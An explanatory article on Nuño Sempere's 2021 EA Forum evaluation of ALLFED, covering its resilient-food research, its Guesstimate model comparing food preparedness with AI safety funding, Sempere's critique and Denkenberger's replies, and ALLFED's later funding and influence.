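# Nuño Sempere's 2021 evaluation of the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED)

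## What Sempere set out to evaluate, and what ALLFED does

The Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED) is a nonprofit that researches how to feed people after a catastrophe that cripples ordinary farming, such as a nuclear war whose smoke blocks the sun for years. Its work interests longtermists, who hold that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority, because such a famine could kill billions, and civilisation might collapse and never recover. Nuño Sempere's *Shallow evaluations of longtermist organizations* briefly assesses a series of groups with longtermist aims, starting with ALLFED. He posted it on 24 June 2021 on the EA Forum, the main discussion site of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out by evidence and argument how to do the most good.

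Sempere is a forecaster who started on public prediction platforms and then joined Samotsvety, a forecasting team that won the CSET-Foretell competition by a very wide margin. He calls himself a non-expert on food science. At the time of the evaluation, he worked at the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute (QURI), a small nonprofit. QURI aims to advance forecasting and epistemics (roughly, the study of how people come to hold accurate beliefs) through research and software, according to *Ozzie Gooen*, the Foresight Institute's profile of Sempere's colleague at QURI. Sempere programmed one of QURI's products, Metaforecast, a search tool that gathered predictions from many platforms. The Survival and Flourishing Fund has funded both QURI and ALLFED, according to the EA Forum's *Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute* and *ALLFED*.

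### ALLFED and resilient foods

ALLFED's *Our History* traces the organization's origins to 2011, when the engineer David Denkenberger read a paper that suggested fungi would rescue the planet if the worst happened. Denkenberger wondered whether people could survive by eating the mushrooms. He and Joshua Pearce developed the question into a book, *Feeding Everyone No Matter What* (2014), which surveyed the foods that might still be available after the worst catastrophes. Ray Taylor, who had worked on disaster response as a medic in Madagascar, saw the book as a way to prepare whole continents and got in touch. He and Denkenberger founded ALLFED in 2017. ALLFED now aims to identify, pilot and prepare such foods, and to help governments and communities use them during a global food shock.

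*Resilient foods for preventing global famine* (García Martínez, Behr and colleagues, 2025) reviews the chain of events that ALLFED prepares for. Three of its four authors work at ALLFED, and the fourth is Pearce. Burning cities send soot into the stratosphere, where it can stay for years, reducing sunlight, temperature and rainfall. In the most severe simulations the review cites, the world loses up to about 90% of its staple crops in the worst year. Stored food would feed everyone for around six months. The review defines a resilient food as one that can feed a significant share of the world's population, maintain high production while resources are scarce, and be scaled up before the stores run out.

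ALLFED studies a sequence of measures instead of a single crop because the hard part is responding quickly. In the first months, people would depend on food that farmers already grow. Livestock eat 36% of the calories in the world's crops, and biofuels and other non-food uses take another 9%. García Martínez and colleagues cite an estimate that diverting feed and biofuel crops to people, together with rationing, careful use of stocks and less waste, would raise the food available from 15% to 51% of what humanity needs. New production would have to supply the rest.

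Some of the food could come from seaweed, which can be farmed with little more than ropes, buoys, anchors and boats. In *Seaweed as a Resilient Food Solution After a Nuclear War*, Jehn, Dingal and colleagues (2024) simulated how well it would grow in a darker, colder ocean. Growth in the tropics held up, and even increased with the severity of the war, because the water layers mix more and bring nutrients up. They estimated that farms could produce the equivalent of 45% of human food demand in roughly 9 to 14 months. That total includes animal feed and biofuel as well as food, and the iodine in seaweed limits how much people could eat directly unless it is treated first. Expansion is limited by how fast people can build farms, which requires making a great deal of rope. Nine months is also longer than six, so the diverted grain would have to cover the shortfall until then.

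Other resilient foods are made in factories. Certain bacteria feed on methane, and a fermentation plant supplied with natural gas can grow them without sunlight and dry them into a protein-rich powder. Companies already make it, mostly for livestock. *Society's Resilience to a Total Loss of Agriculture* (2025) identifies the process as one of the most scalable ways for the United States to produce food without farms, although current products do not provide complete nutrition. *Methane Single Cell Protein* estimates that production could meet the whole world's protein requirement in 2.5 to 4.5 years, with an expected retail price of $3 to $5 per dry kilogram. Scaling up would take much longer than for seaweed and would require working power grids and supply chains.

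Mushrooms have proved less promising. World mushroom production in 2021 could meet about 0.2% of humanity's minimum calorie needs. García Martínez and colleagues judge mushrooms expensive per calorie and now see them mainly as a source of micronutrients such as vitamin D.

Almost none of this requires building anything in advance. Denkenberger explained in the comments under Sempere's post that countries would convert paper factories to food production after the catastrophe, and would not need to spend billions of dollars beforehand. Donors to ALLFED therefore pay for research and planning, in the hope that a government that already had a tested plan would act months sooner than one without. A small nonprofit could plausibly affect the survival of billions of people this way, but this is also why its effect is so hard to measure. The seaweed studies and the 2025 review did not exist when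 Sempere wrote. He worked from ALLFED's website, its 2020 annual summary and its model of its own impact. He also used the term "alternative" food, which Denkenberger mentioned in the same comments ALLFED was changing to "resilient foods".

### A test of quantified evaluation

ALLFED was one of nine organisations in the main body of the post, with three more in an appendix. Sempere wanted to find out how useful a "quantified evaluation" would be for longtermist work. His model was GiveWell, a charity evaluator that estimates how much good a donation does and ranks charities accordingly. He at first expected results like GiveWell's but many orders of magnitude more uncertain, and he thought that even these could guide a choice. For example, organisation A might produce between 1 and 1,000,000 units of good for a given amount of resources, and organisation B between 0.01 and 1,000. The ranges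 overlap, so B might turn out better, but a donor should still pick A because the middle of its range on a logarithmic scale is 1,000, while the middle of B's is about 3.

Sempere never got as far as comparing the organisations. That would have required quantifying every remaining uncertainty about each of them and converting the results into a common unit, and no satisfactory unit existed. He considered "quality-adjusted research projects", but a good project in one field may matter far more than an equally good one in another. He also considered the "microtopia", one millionth of the value of an ideal longtermist future, which he attributed to the researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt by way of "oral lore", and a comparison with the least valuable longtermist grant that the large funder Open Philanthropy was still willing to make. At the end of the main text, Sempere raised a deeper difficulty,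 which is that longtermists expect to do more good precisely where results are harder to measure, and this "plays badly with evaluation efforts".

Michael Aird, a researcher who worked for two of the organisations in the post, asked in the comments what the post was for. Sempere described a narrower purpose than the title might suggest.

- Guiding small donors had not been an aim, though he did not mind if it happened.
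- For gifts above $50,000, he hoped to inform the research that a donor might commission before giving. Spending $5,000 to $10,000 on a better version of the post could plausibly, he thought, improve a $50,000 donation by more than 10 to 20%.
- He did not mean to hold organisations to account, and feedback to them was at most a secondary purpose.
- He did want to see whether this sort of evaluation could be done at all, to learn about the field himself, and to show what an institute like QURI could do.

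So the ALLFED entry was a trial of a method, not a recommendation for or against donating.

For each organisation, Sempere listed the questions that someone would have to answer to arrive at a number, then gave "tentative answers". The questions differ between organisations, though he later wondered whether a single rubric would have worked better. He listed eight for ALLFED. The first three are about whether anybody should be working on the problem, and the other five are about how well ALLFED does so.

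| Question | What the entry offers |
|---|---|
| **The case for the area** | |
| How probable is a non-AI catastrophe that kills at least 10% of humanity, but not all of it, in the next 50 to 100 years? | Pointers to two collections of estimates, and Sempere's own inputs to a revised model |
| How much would such a catastrophe reduce the value of the future? | An answer only by way of the model |
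| How does this work compare with work in other areas? | A comparison with reducing risks from AI, and with nothing else |
| **Execution** | |
| Is ALLFED making progress on its agenda of feeding everyone no matter what? | A description of the research, without a judgement of progress |
| Is that progress in lobbying or in research? | No answer |
| How strong are its papers and public writing, on a scale of 1 to 5? | No score, only impressions from colleagues |
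| Is ALLFED cost-effective? | "Unclear", for want of figures on staff and budget |
| Is it a good influence on its team, and how would employees and volunteers rate their time there? | No answer |

Nearly all the numbers are in the upper part of the table, partly because ALLFED had published a model of its own impact, which gave Sempere specific claims to dispute. Nobody had published a comparable assessment of ALLFED's papers for him to check, and a score out of five from a self-described non-expert would have given readers little information.

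The unanswered question about the team comes last on the list, but it may be more important than that position implies. Aird thought a substantial part of ALLFED's value might lie in training people who go on to do other useful work. Poor training could also do harm, if volunteers picked up bad research or modelling habits and carried them elsewhere. He guessed that the effect was positive, but he had not looked closely.

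### How much weight Sempere put on it

Sempere labelled the whole post "fairly uncertain" and cautioned readers against using the evaluations for real decisions as they stood. He was "fairly sure" of his points about ALLFED's model of its own impact, but "unsure" about the quality of its work, since there he relied on what others had told him. This distinction is probably the most useful part of the entry.

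Sempere also published his error rates from earlier evaluations. In a post on 24 grants by the Long-Term Future Fund, he counted 2 significant mistakes and about half a dozen minor ones. In another, on ten prize-winning forum posts, he found significant errors in at least 3 of the evaluations. At those rates, evaluating a dozen organisations would produce between one and four significant mistakes. The ALLFED entry did contain some. Two days after publication, Sempere conceded in a reply to Denkenberger that he had probably misread part of the model and had most likely sent an inquiry to the wrong web domain.

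When a reader asked how long the entire project had taken, Sempere estimated two weeks to a month, not full-time. He hadn't recorded how long he spent on each organisation, but even a full working month would average less than two days for each of the twelve.

Readers still liked the post, which drew 193 points and 34 comments. Aird welcomed it because people rarely published evaluations that were more than cursory or purely qualitative. Gooen hoped that people independent of the large organisations would eventually take over most such evaluations. Most of the discussion was about other entries, and Sempere mainly discussed ALLFED with Denkenberger, who had an obvious stake in the outcome. The warm reception is therefore not much evidence that anyone had checked the ALLFED section.

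Sempere concluded that the case for having an organisation in this area was "relatively solid", but he disagreed strongly with ALLFED's estimates of its own impact. He also remained unsure whether ALLFED could do the work competently and at reasonable cost, though he thought independent experts might largely resolve that doubt.

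## The cost-effectiveness model and Sempere's revision of it

Sempere disputed an estimate from November 2018. In *Cost-effectiveness of foods for global catastrophes*, Denkenberger (2018) compared preparing resilient foods with research on the safety of artificial intelligence (AI), which many longtermists considered their top priority. He concluded, with about 95% confidence, that the next dollar would do more for the long-term future if spent on resilient foods. ALLFED's 2020 annual summary still linked to the model to support Denkenberger's belief that ALLFED's work was the most cost-effective way, at the margin, to improve the long-term future.

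### How the model works

Denkenberger built the model in Guesstimate, an online spreadsheet whose cells hold ranges instead of single numbers. The software draws a random value from each range, does the calculation, and repeats this thousands of times (the Monte Carlo method), so the answer is also a range. "95% confidence" means that resilient foods are more cost-effective than AI safety in about 95% of the draws.

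The model puts no value on the future itself. It expresses every gain and loss as a percentage of humanity's long-term potential, meaning the value its future could have. For each of two catastrophes, the core of the calculation is a product:

*gain per dollar = yearly probability × years that the preparation stays useful × share of long-term potential lost × share of that loss prevented ÷ cost*

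The first catastrophe is full-scale nuclear war. The second is a sudden loss of about a tenth of world food production, which might follow a large volcanic eruption, a regional nuclear war, a new crop disease or extreme weather on several continents at once. People could in principle absorb a loss of that size by wasting less food and feeding less grain to animals. But food prices would rise beyond what the poorest people could afford, and Denkenberger cited an estimate of 500 million expected deaths.

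Neither event is likely to kill everyone. An earlier version of the model therefore counted only the chance that civilisation would collapse and never recover. In 2018 Denkenberger added other routes to lasting damage, such as a traumatised world sliding into global totalitarianism, or worse human values becoming fixed in a future advanced AI. Foods looked about ten times better relative to AI safety than before, largely because of this change.

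| Input | Full-scale nuclear war | 10% food shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly probability | 0.02% to 7% | 3% (mean) |
| Long-term potential lost (mean) | 17% | 5% |
| Share of that loss prevented by spending $100 million (mean) | 17% | 25% |
| Reduction for moral hazard (mean) | 4% | 2% |

Moral hazard here means that governments with a backup food plan might fear nuclear winter less and keep larger arsenals. Denkenberger thought the effect was small.

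As a rough calculation with single numbers, suppose nuclear war has a 1% chance each year and the preparation stays useful for 20 years, which was Denkenberger's time horizon. Nuclear war then contributes 20% × 17% × 17%, or about 0.6 percentage points of humanity's long-term potential, and the food shortfall contributes 60% × 5% × 25%, or about 0.7 points. The food shortfall is milder but contributes about as much because it is much more probable. The same was true in Denkenberger's full model.

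The AI half of the comparison came from the Oxford Prioritisation Project, which had drawn on work by Owen Cotton-Barratt and Daniel Dewey. *Long term cost-effectiveness of resilient foods for global catastrophes* (Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues, 2022), the later journal version, sets out its steps. The model starts with the share of long-term potential that AI is expected to destroy, then estimates the share of this loss that people would avert by doubling all the safety work that would otherwise happen (3% on average, in the journal version). Dividing the averted loss by the expected number of researchers, about 500, gives the effect of adding one more. The model then raises that figure, since a new researcher may attract others, and divides it by the cost of a career, about $6 million. The result applies to a dollar added after AI safety has already received about $3 billion.

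Denkenberger did not defend these AI assumptions in the 2018 post. He did correct the borrowed model where it allowed negative probabilities of catastrophe. This correction made AI safety look twice as cost-effective, which worked against his own conclusion.

### Where the inputs came from

The figures for loss and prevention come from a survey that Denkenberger sent to 31 researchers who study global catastrophic risks. He received seven replies, including his own. He asked how much of humanity's potential each catastrophe would destroy, how much of the damage ALLFED's work had already averted, and how much more a programme of roughly $100 million would avert.

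Seven replies are very few for an estimate of this kind, and the 24 people who did not answer may well have thought less of the idea. Michael Aird, commenting under Sempere's post, found the cost-effectiveness "quite hard to believe" and asked how Denkenberger had chosen the researchers, though he could not see an obvious major flaw elsewhere in the model. The wording of the questions was also a problem, because asking for the "percent mitigation" from a programme presupposes that it would mitigate something. Denkenberger and colleagues later acknowledged this bias and disclosed that four of the eight replies behind the journal version came from people affiliated with ALLFED.

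The journal version also put the mean loss from nuclear war at 42%, up from 17% in the 2018 post. One additional reply cannot explain the difference, because that reply would have to be above 200%. Either the answers or the averaging method must have changed, and either way the input was much less settled than it appears when reported as a single mean.

However, Denkenberger reported that his own estimates tended to be close to the survey's median, which was less favourable to foods than the mean he used. And 80,000 Hours, which advises people on high-impact careers, had put the loss from nuclear war at 30%, well above the model's 17%.

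Soon after the 2018 post appeared, a commenter objected to its estimate of the probability of nuclear war. Denkenberger had taken his range from a 2013 study by Anthony Barrett and colleagues, who estimated how often a false alarm might lead the United States or Russia to launch. The commenter pointed out that 7% a year implies a nuclear war about every 14 years, which is hard to reconcile with more than 70 years without one. Denkenberger agreed that this record would rule out the top of the range.

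He offered two other estimates. The first treated every possible yearly probability of nuclear war as equally likely at the start, then took account of 72 years without one, which brought the average down to about 1.4%. The Oxford researcher Anders Sandberg, who made his own version of the model, had lowered this to 0.7%. The second estimate, from another model, was roughly 1%. Denkenberger concluded that his figure was of the right order of magnitude, and noted that Barrett's range left out deliberate attacks and wars involving China. This seems a fair defence of the middle of Denkenberger's range but not of the top, where a few very high draws can raise the average a lot in a model of this kind.

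The same commenter asked about research suggesting that nuclear war might not cause a nuclear winter. Denkenberger replied that his simulations had produced a near-total crop collapse in only about 20% of full-scale wars, or about half if both sides aimed to kill as many people as possible. The 2018 model has no separate input for this uncertainty. The survey respondents had to allow for it when they estimated the damage from a war and how much of it food could prevent, and there is no way to check whether they did.

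### The next dollar and the 100 millionth

Denkenberger gave one set of results for a dollar donated now and another for the last dollar of a $100 million programme. Foods were about 300 times as cost-effective as AI safety for the first, and about 3 times for the second. The corresponding confidence that foods were better at all was about 95% and 60%. (The results section of the post has about 90% where the summary has 95%. Sempere quoted the summary.)

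The gap between the two comes from assuming logarithmic returns, which means that each doubling of total spending buys the same amount of progress. The value of one more dollar is then inversely proportional to total spending so far, so a dollar added to $1 million is worth 100 times as much as a dollar added to $100 million. ALLFED estimated that less than $1 million had gone directly into this work, mostly as volunteer time.

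Averaged over the whole $100 million, foods were about 15 times as cost-effective as AI safety, and both ratios can be derived from this figure. Total progress grows with the logarithm of spending, so the progress made between $1 million and $100 million is proportional to the natural logarithm of 100, which is about 4.6. The first dollar is therefore worth about 21 times the average dollar, and the last about a fifth of the average. Multiplying 15 by these factors gives ratios of roughly 300 and 3.

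Diminishing returns are plausible, because the first dollars could pay for cheap and valuable steps, such as preparing to tell governments and journalists in a crisis that these foods exist. The exact factor of 100 is much less certain, because it depends on what counts as past spending. Companies have probably spent tens of millions of dollars developing mushrooms and methane-fed bacteria for ordinary commercial reasons. If $10 million of that were relevant to disaster planning, the next dollar would be worth only 10 times as much as the 100 millionth. Denkenberger thought commercial spending matters for the later, technical part of the programme and hardly at all for the first steps.

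### Sempere's version

Sempere kept the structure of the model and put in his own numbers. He got a probability of roughly 50% that the next dollar does more good spent on foods than on AI safety, and 15% for a $100 million programme. He endorsed the 50% but thought the 15% was probably too low.

Sempere's intuitions about the chance of catastrophe changed depending on whether he thought about one year or a century, and he suspected that he was reluctant to go below 1% even for a single year. He therefore calculated most of his yearly figures from his estimates for 100 years. He described the second catastrophe as one that kills 10% of the population, but in Denkenberger's model it is a 10% fall in food production, which is presumably more common. If Sempere chose his probability with deaths in mind, it may have been too low.

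Sempere concluded from his 50% that ALLFED's 95% was "uncalibrated/untrustworthy", but also that the case for the cause area was somewhat more robust than one might have thought. A forecaster is well calibrated if the things they call 95% likely happen about 95% of the time, and it is hard to trust the 95% that much when it falls to 50% after another person fills in the same spreadsheet.

Denkenberger had told the 2018 commenter that someone 100 times less optimistic about foods would still be about 60% confident that the next dollar should go to them. If Sempere's ranges were about as wide, his inputs must have been more pessimistic than that, yet foods still came out about as cost-effective as the cause that many longtermists ranked first. His rerun therefore casts doubt on the precision of ALLFED's estimates but is still fairly favorable to work on foods.

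Sandberg's version of the model gave an average cost-effectiveness similar to Denkenberger's, although he rated work on the 10% food shortfall about 100 times less cost-effective than work on nuclear war. His confidence in foods was higher than Denkenberger's, at nearly 100% for the next dollar and about 80% for the 100 millionth, because he had entered narrower ranges. The percentages therefore depend heavily on how sure each person was of their own inputs.

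The main limit of such a model is probably that it cannot turn seven opinions about the distant future into a measurement. Its confidence figure also leaves out the chance that the whole structure is wrong. For example, the model treats the two risks as independent, although a nuclear war could delay or prevent the development of advanced AI. The journal version acknowledges that this kind of uncertainty, which the calculation leaves out, is larger than the uncertainty it includes. Such a model can still show which assumptions a conclusion depends on, and whether people who disagree about the conclusion disagree about probability, damage or cost.

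Sempere's 50% has the same weakness, since his numbers were guesses too.

### The exchange with Denkenberger

The comments show where Sempere and Denkenberger differed. In ALLFED's model, spending $30 million to $200 million would prevent 3% to 50% of the long-term damage from nuclear war, whereas Sempere estimated that $50 million to $50 billion would prevent 0% to 15%.

The larger disagreement is over cost. The midpoint of Sempere's cost range, on a logarithmic scale, is about $1.6 billion, about 20 times ALLFED's. His middle value for prevention is 7.5%, a little under half the survey's 17%.

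Sempere worried about cost overruns. His footnotes mention the Manhattan Project, which started small in 1939 and grew to more than 130,000 employees and about $23 billion in 2019 money, and the F-35 fighter jet, with expected lifetime costs of around $1.5 trillion. He pictured "serious paranoid preparation", with some factories already running and supply chains in place. Denkenberger answered that the model's cost covers only planning, research and development, not the conversion of factories after the disaster. Weapons programmes are therefore a poor comparison for ALLFED's budget, though they may be a good guide to the cost of the conversion.

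Denkenberger argued that counting the omitted later cost would help his case, since resilient foods could save money during the catastrophe. In *Food Without Sun* (2019), Denkenberger, Pearce and colleagues had modelled food prices during a five-year winter. With stored food alone, the price of dry food would climb to about $100 per kilogram as people bid for what was left, and only about 10% of the population would survive. Denkenberger put the total spending in this case at about $90 trillion. If resilient foods sold for $2.50 per dry kilogram, 97% would survive and the world would spend about $20 trillion.

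The saving depends on the price. At $8 per kilogram, about 70% survive and total spending falls by half. Methane-fed protein, at an expected $3 to $5, lies between the two cases. The calculation also assumes that global trade continues and that nobody fights over food, which are strong assumptions after a nuclear war. Still, the argument answers the objection that ALLFED had hidden a huge cost, and Sempere said he would read the paper.

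He then estimated that ALLFED's cheaper plan might have an effect 2 to 10 times smaller than the more expensive one, because he expected any preparation to fail in part, be ignored or be forgotten by institutions. Since the cheaper plan costs about 20 times less, this would make ALLFED's work look roughly 2 to 10 times better per dollar than in his original comparison.

Denkenberger also suspected that Sempere had misread the range of 3% to 50%. Sempere had written that affecting 3% to 50% of humanity's future impact would be very hard even in extreme circumstances, but the range is a share of the damage done by a nuclear war, not of the whole future. In Denkenberger's example, there is a 10% chance of full-scale nuclear war in the next 30 years, such a war would destroy 10% of humanity's long-term potential, and preparation would prevent 50% of that loss. The gain is then 10% × 10% × 50%,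 or 0.5 percentage points.

Sempere conceded this misreading. He raised his own range for prevention from 0–5% to 0–15% in the spreadsheet but did not update the post, so the published 50% and 15% predate the correction. He said the change affected his estimates only slightly and that ALLFED's estimates still seemed very high.

Denkenberger's example uses the top of ALLFED's range for its last factor, the share of damage prevented. The illustrative table below keeps his first two factors at 10% and varies only this share.

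| Share of damage prevented | Basis | Gain in long-term potential |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | Denkenberger's example | 0.5 percentage points |
| 17% | Mean of the 2018 survey | 0.17 points |
| 7.5% | Middle of Sempere's corrected range, for his more expensive plan | 0.075 points |
| 0.75% to 3.75% | The same, reduced 2 to 10 times for ALLFED's cheaper plan | 0.0075 to 0.0375 points |

The figures in the last row are between 13 and 67 times smaller than those in the first. A longtermist might still consider this a bargain, since even a hundredth of a percentage point of humanity's future is an enormous amount for less than $200 million. The model therefore has to include another cause for comparison, and errors in its AI half matter as much as errors in its food half.

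Sempere's last argument was an analogy with somebody in 1980 who had $100 million and knew that a pandemic or another global financial crisis would come within 100 years, but not the details. He doubted that this person could have reduced the harm from COVID-19 or the 2008 crash by more than 10%. Denkenberger replied that the cases differ because others had already spent billions of dollars preparing for pandemics, whereas ALLFED could find no preparation for feeding populations through a catastrophe lasting several years. He argued that the first money spent on a neglected problem should achieve much more.

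That is a reasonable point about where to give, but it again relies on logarithmic returns, the assumption responsible for most of the 300-fold advantage. The pandemic example also partly supports Sempere's view, since many of the governments that spent those billions still handled COVID-19 badly, which is the kind of failure he expected. Denkenberger accepted that a food plan could fail in many ways and proposed using part of the money to keep institutions up to date as their staff changed.

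## Testimony and public records on ALLFED's competence, funding and influence

Sempere's doubts about ALLFED's competence rest on much weaker evidence than his dispute with its model, where he had a spreadsheet to correct. He based these doubts on a quick look at the organisation, the opinions of people he knew, and his inability to find a few facts about its finances.

### What Sempere's colleagues thought

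As a non-expert, Sempere was at first inclined to trust ALLFED's view that its work was valuable, at least compared with other things it could do about the same problem. He became less sure after talking to colleagues and collaborators, some of whom had the impression that ALLFED was not particularly competent and that its work was not of high quality.

Sempere gave no names, numbers or examples, so readers cannot tell whether these people knew any food science, had read ALLFED's papers, or had picked up their opinions from one another. The last is a serious possibility because effective altruism is a small community. Impressions like these can justify looking further, but they can't settle whether the work is good. Sempere used them in roughly this way, noting that he was relying on other people's impressions and saying he would like independent experts to compare ALLFED's work with other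 research in the area.

The impressions are still worth something, because people often criticise an organisation only in private. In the comments, Ozzie Gooen said of a different organisation that he thought people with bad experiences were probably wary of offending anyone, so public testimony tends to be too positive.

In the same post, Sempere followed up a rumour from a colleague that something was "weird" about the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge. He skimmed its members' past research and judged about 5 of them to be aligned with longtermist aims, 4 uncertain, and 14 unaligned or unproductive. Commenters found this "almost unfairly subjective", but readers could at least repeat the exercise. He did nothing similar for ALLFED, whose papers on seaweed and fermentation are harder for a forecaster to judge.

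Later in 2021, advisers to the Survival and Flourishing Fund heard similar complaints while deciding how much money ALLFED should get. One of them, Zvi Mowshowitz, recalled in *Zvi's Thoughts on the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF)* worries that ALLFED was amateurish, that its foods might not be feasible, and that it could not use much more money. He found another worry, about ALLFED's honesty, the strangest. It came from reports of essentially "bad vibes", a general sense that ALLFED lacked rigour and candour.

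The advisers asked many questions because the grant might be large, and this led to one concrete complaint. ALLFED had estimated the yearly chance of nuclear war by averaging a range of probabilities, but had not lowered the result to account for the decades without a nuclear war. ALLFED had not corrected this after someone pointed it out. A commenter had made much the same objection to Denkenberger's cost-effectiveness post in 2018.

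Mowshowitz counted this moderately against ALLFED, but his own rough estimate of its impact still came out strongly in its favour. He suspected that much of the unease was really about an outsider claiming enormous impact, though he admitted this was somewhat uncharitable. The advisers broadly agreed to fund ALLFED anyway.

After Mowshowitz published his account, Denkenberger contacted him, and they spent several hours on the phone working out how to do the calculation. In a postscript from March 2022, he wrote that he was satisfied with the corrected estimate and did not doubt ALLFED's good faith. ALLFED (2022) reported that the correction did not notably change the results.

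This episode is probably the best test of the hearsay, although the advisers may have heard from some of the same people as Sempere. Questioning turned a vague complaint into a specific one about a statistical step. The failing was real, since the error favoured ALLFED and more than three years passed between the 2018 comment and the correction. But it concerned ALLFED's estimate of its own importance, not its research on food. Mowshowitz's endorsement also provides little evidence about that research. He asked people who might know whether the foods were feasible, mostly heard that they didn't know either, and relied on his general view that the people who notice a neglected problem should get a chance to solve it.

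ALLFED said in a 2026 comment that Sempere had recently told people he respected it more. This account is also second-hand, and ALLFED is an interested party.

### The COVID-19 work

Sempere thought ALLFED's work on COVID-19 in 2020 had been "a bit of a distraction", though he granted that one could see the pandemic as a test run for a global catastrophe. The subject was not entirely new to ALLFED, since Denkenberger's 2018 post had mentioned pandemics that disrupt the food trade and cause famine in countries that import their food.

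ALLFED has since made pandemics a regular part of its work. Garcia (2025), in *Support ALLFED at a critical juncture for global food resilience*, asked donors for $80,000 to plan how essential workers could keep food, water and power flowing during an extreme pandemic. If too many of these workers fell ill or stayed at home, industry could fail, cutting off the fuel and fertiliser that farming depends on.

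That is a coherent reason to work on pandemics, but Sempere's worry about focus may be more relevant now than it was in 2021. The same appeal covers retrofitting cars to generate electricity, and persuading fluorescent bulb makers to campaign for indoor air standards so that more germ-killing ultraviolet lamps would be available in a pandemic. These projects are very different from ALLFED's work on seaweed, and ALLFED now has fewer people to do them.

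### The missing budget and the wrong address

Sempere could not judge whether ALLFED was cost-effective because he did not know what it cost, and he found no budget on its website. He also did not know how many full-time employees it had, or how many of them did research rather than administration. He wrote that he had asked for the 2020 figures and received no answer.

Such figures influenced his other evaluations. For example, a group working with the UK Parliament on behalf of future generations had spent roughly $40,000 on one full-time employee in 2020. He called this very inexpensive and wrote that the group would be at the top of his list if it wanted to hire.

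Denkenberger replied two days after publication that ALLFED tried to answer inquiries quickly, but had looked back and found none from Sempere. Sempere answered that this was most likely his own fault, as he had probably confused allfed.org with allfed.info, ALLFED's real address. Denkenberger added that ALLFED had tried to buy the .org domain, but it was not for sale.

The unanswered inquiries are therefore no evidence that ALLFED was evasive. Sempere left the original sentence in the post, so anyone who skips the comments will get the wrong impression. Denkenberger did not supply the missing numbers in his reply, but said that ALLFED would soon finalise its 2020 report with financial details. By contrast, a staff member of Rethink Priorities, another organisation in the post, gave its longtermist staffing in the comments, down to fractions of a position.

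Registered US charities generally have to file a public yearly return, Form 990. Sempere noted that ALLFED had none because it was not a registered charity. Until 2022 it operated under a fiscal sponsor, a registered charity that handles money for projects without charitable status of their own. ALLFED then registered as a 501(c)(3) non-profit, a step the pandemic had delayed. Donors can now check its finances in public returns instead of relying on email.

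### Growth and contraction since 2021

ALLFED's funding increased substantially a few months after the evaluation. It reported receiving $1,154,000 through the Survival and Flourishing Fund in 2021 from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who finances much of the fund's giving. That was most of the nearly $1.3 million ALLFED had received through the fund by June 2022.

The size of the grant is good evidence that at least one adviser was enthusiastic about ALLFED, but weaker evidence that the group considered it competent. According to Mowshowitz, each adviser had a view of how much money ALLFED could use, and it received the highest of these amounts. The advisers also discussed a "hindsight grant", which would reward ALLFED for having opened up a valuable field even if they expected little from its future work.

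ALLFED expanded in 2022. It received 196 applications for research posts, gave 120 of the applicants a research task, interviewed 35, invited 21 to a paid trial and hired six. It also took on several people in operations and communications.

In November 2022 the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed, along with the FTX Future Fund, a large longtermist funder that had given ALLFED a grant. ALLFED said Tallinn's money was a major reason it could survive the loss. It also thanked Denkenberger for continuing to take "a large negative salary", which presumably means he gives the organisation more than it pays him.

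ALLFED appealed for donations again in November 2024. A year later, Garcia wrote that a lack of funding had forced ALLFED to halve its team and programmes in 2025.

| Date | Amount | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 2018 | Under $1 million | ALLFED's estimate of all direct spending on the problem so far |
| 2021 | $1,154,000 | Received through the Survival and Flourishing Fund |
| November 2022 | $1.3 million | Sought for three lines of research, enough for about 13 full-time posts |
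| November 2025 | About $400,000 | Sought to keep the core team and main projects going for a year, beyond what ALLFED expected from major funders |

Garcia estimated that one full-time researcher with support costs about $80,000, so $400,000 would pay for roughly five. He attributed the shortage to funders. Since 2024, most funders of work on global catastrophes have moved the vast majority of their efforts to AI and the biological risks it creates, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund has almost entirely stopped supporting anything else in the field. Other donors have been trying to fill the gap that USAID, the American aid agency, left in global health.

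If this is right, the cuts reflect a change in priorities rather than a judgement on ALLFED. A charity appealing for money is unlikely to mention a funder who has lost confidence in it, so this explanation should be treated with some caution. But funders withdrawing from the whole field would have hurt even an excellent organisation.

Under the logarithmic returns in Denkenberger's model, the earlier growth also weakens the case for donating. The 2021 funding alone exceeded all direct spending up to 2018, so once ALLFED had spent the money, another dollar was worth less than half as much as in 2018.

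### Has ALLFED already made the world safer?

In a 2018 survey, Denkenberger asked researchers what ALLFED had achieved so far. On average, they estimated that its work had already reduced the long-term damage from a full-scale nuclear war by 4%, and from a 10% food shortfall by 5%. These figures include the work ALLFED's researchers did before they founded it.

For nuclear war, that is about a quarter of what the same respondents expected from a further $100 million, although ALLFED's first few papers and workshops had cost less than $1 million.

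A commenter asked Denkenberger how this could have happened. Denkenberger thought the averages "a little high", but found it plausible that the existing work could save many lives if a catastrophe came soon. He suggested several ways:

- Governments might search the web, find ALLFED's materials, and realise that they could feed everyone by cooperating. They might then not resort to force to secure food for their own people.
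- Journalists who already knew ALLFED might call and run hopeful stories, which could reach political leaders.
- People with some influence in the US, UK and Indian governments, whom ALLFED had already talked to, might pass the message upwards.
- The message might spread on social media.

Even if governments ignored all this, some households could use the simpler methods themselves. Denkenberger added that governments might already have made plans because of ALLFED without telling it, perhaps in secret.

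All of these are possible, but nobody can check the last one, and most of the others require several people in turn to act well during a global catastrophe. ALLFED's audience was also small. Denkenberger estimated that about 700,000 people worldwide had heard of these foods, or roughly one person in 10,000. A government might also have thought of some of these foods without help, since a few were already on sale. ALLFED's contribution would then be the time it saved, which is very hard to estimate.

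ALLFED has made a stronger argument about its research. In a response to *Resilience to Nuclear and Volcanic Winter*, a report by the research group CEARCH, it pointed out that much of the analysis behind the report drew on basic research into food consumption, production and trade after a catastrophe. That research did not exist before organisations like ALLFED began it. This claim is more modest than the claim about 4% of the damage from a nuclear war, but much easier to believe.

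Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 partly tested whether ALLFED could have influence through its government contacts. ALLFED reported that it briefed several NATO governments and UN agencies early in the war. Its advice concerned fertiliser, supply chains and raising world food production, which are all part of ordinary agriculture. It also briefed senior officials from several permanent members of the UN Security Council about nuclear winter, including the role of resilient foods. ALLFED understood that the early briefings had informed how large states and development banks responded, but it did not name the governments or describe a decision that any of them had changed.

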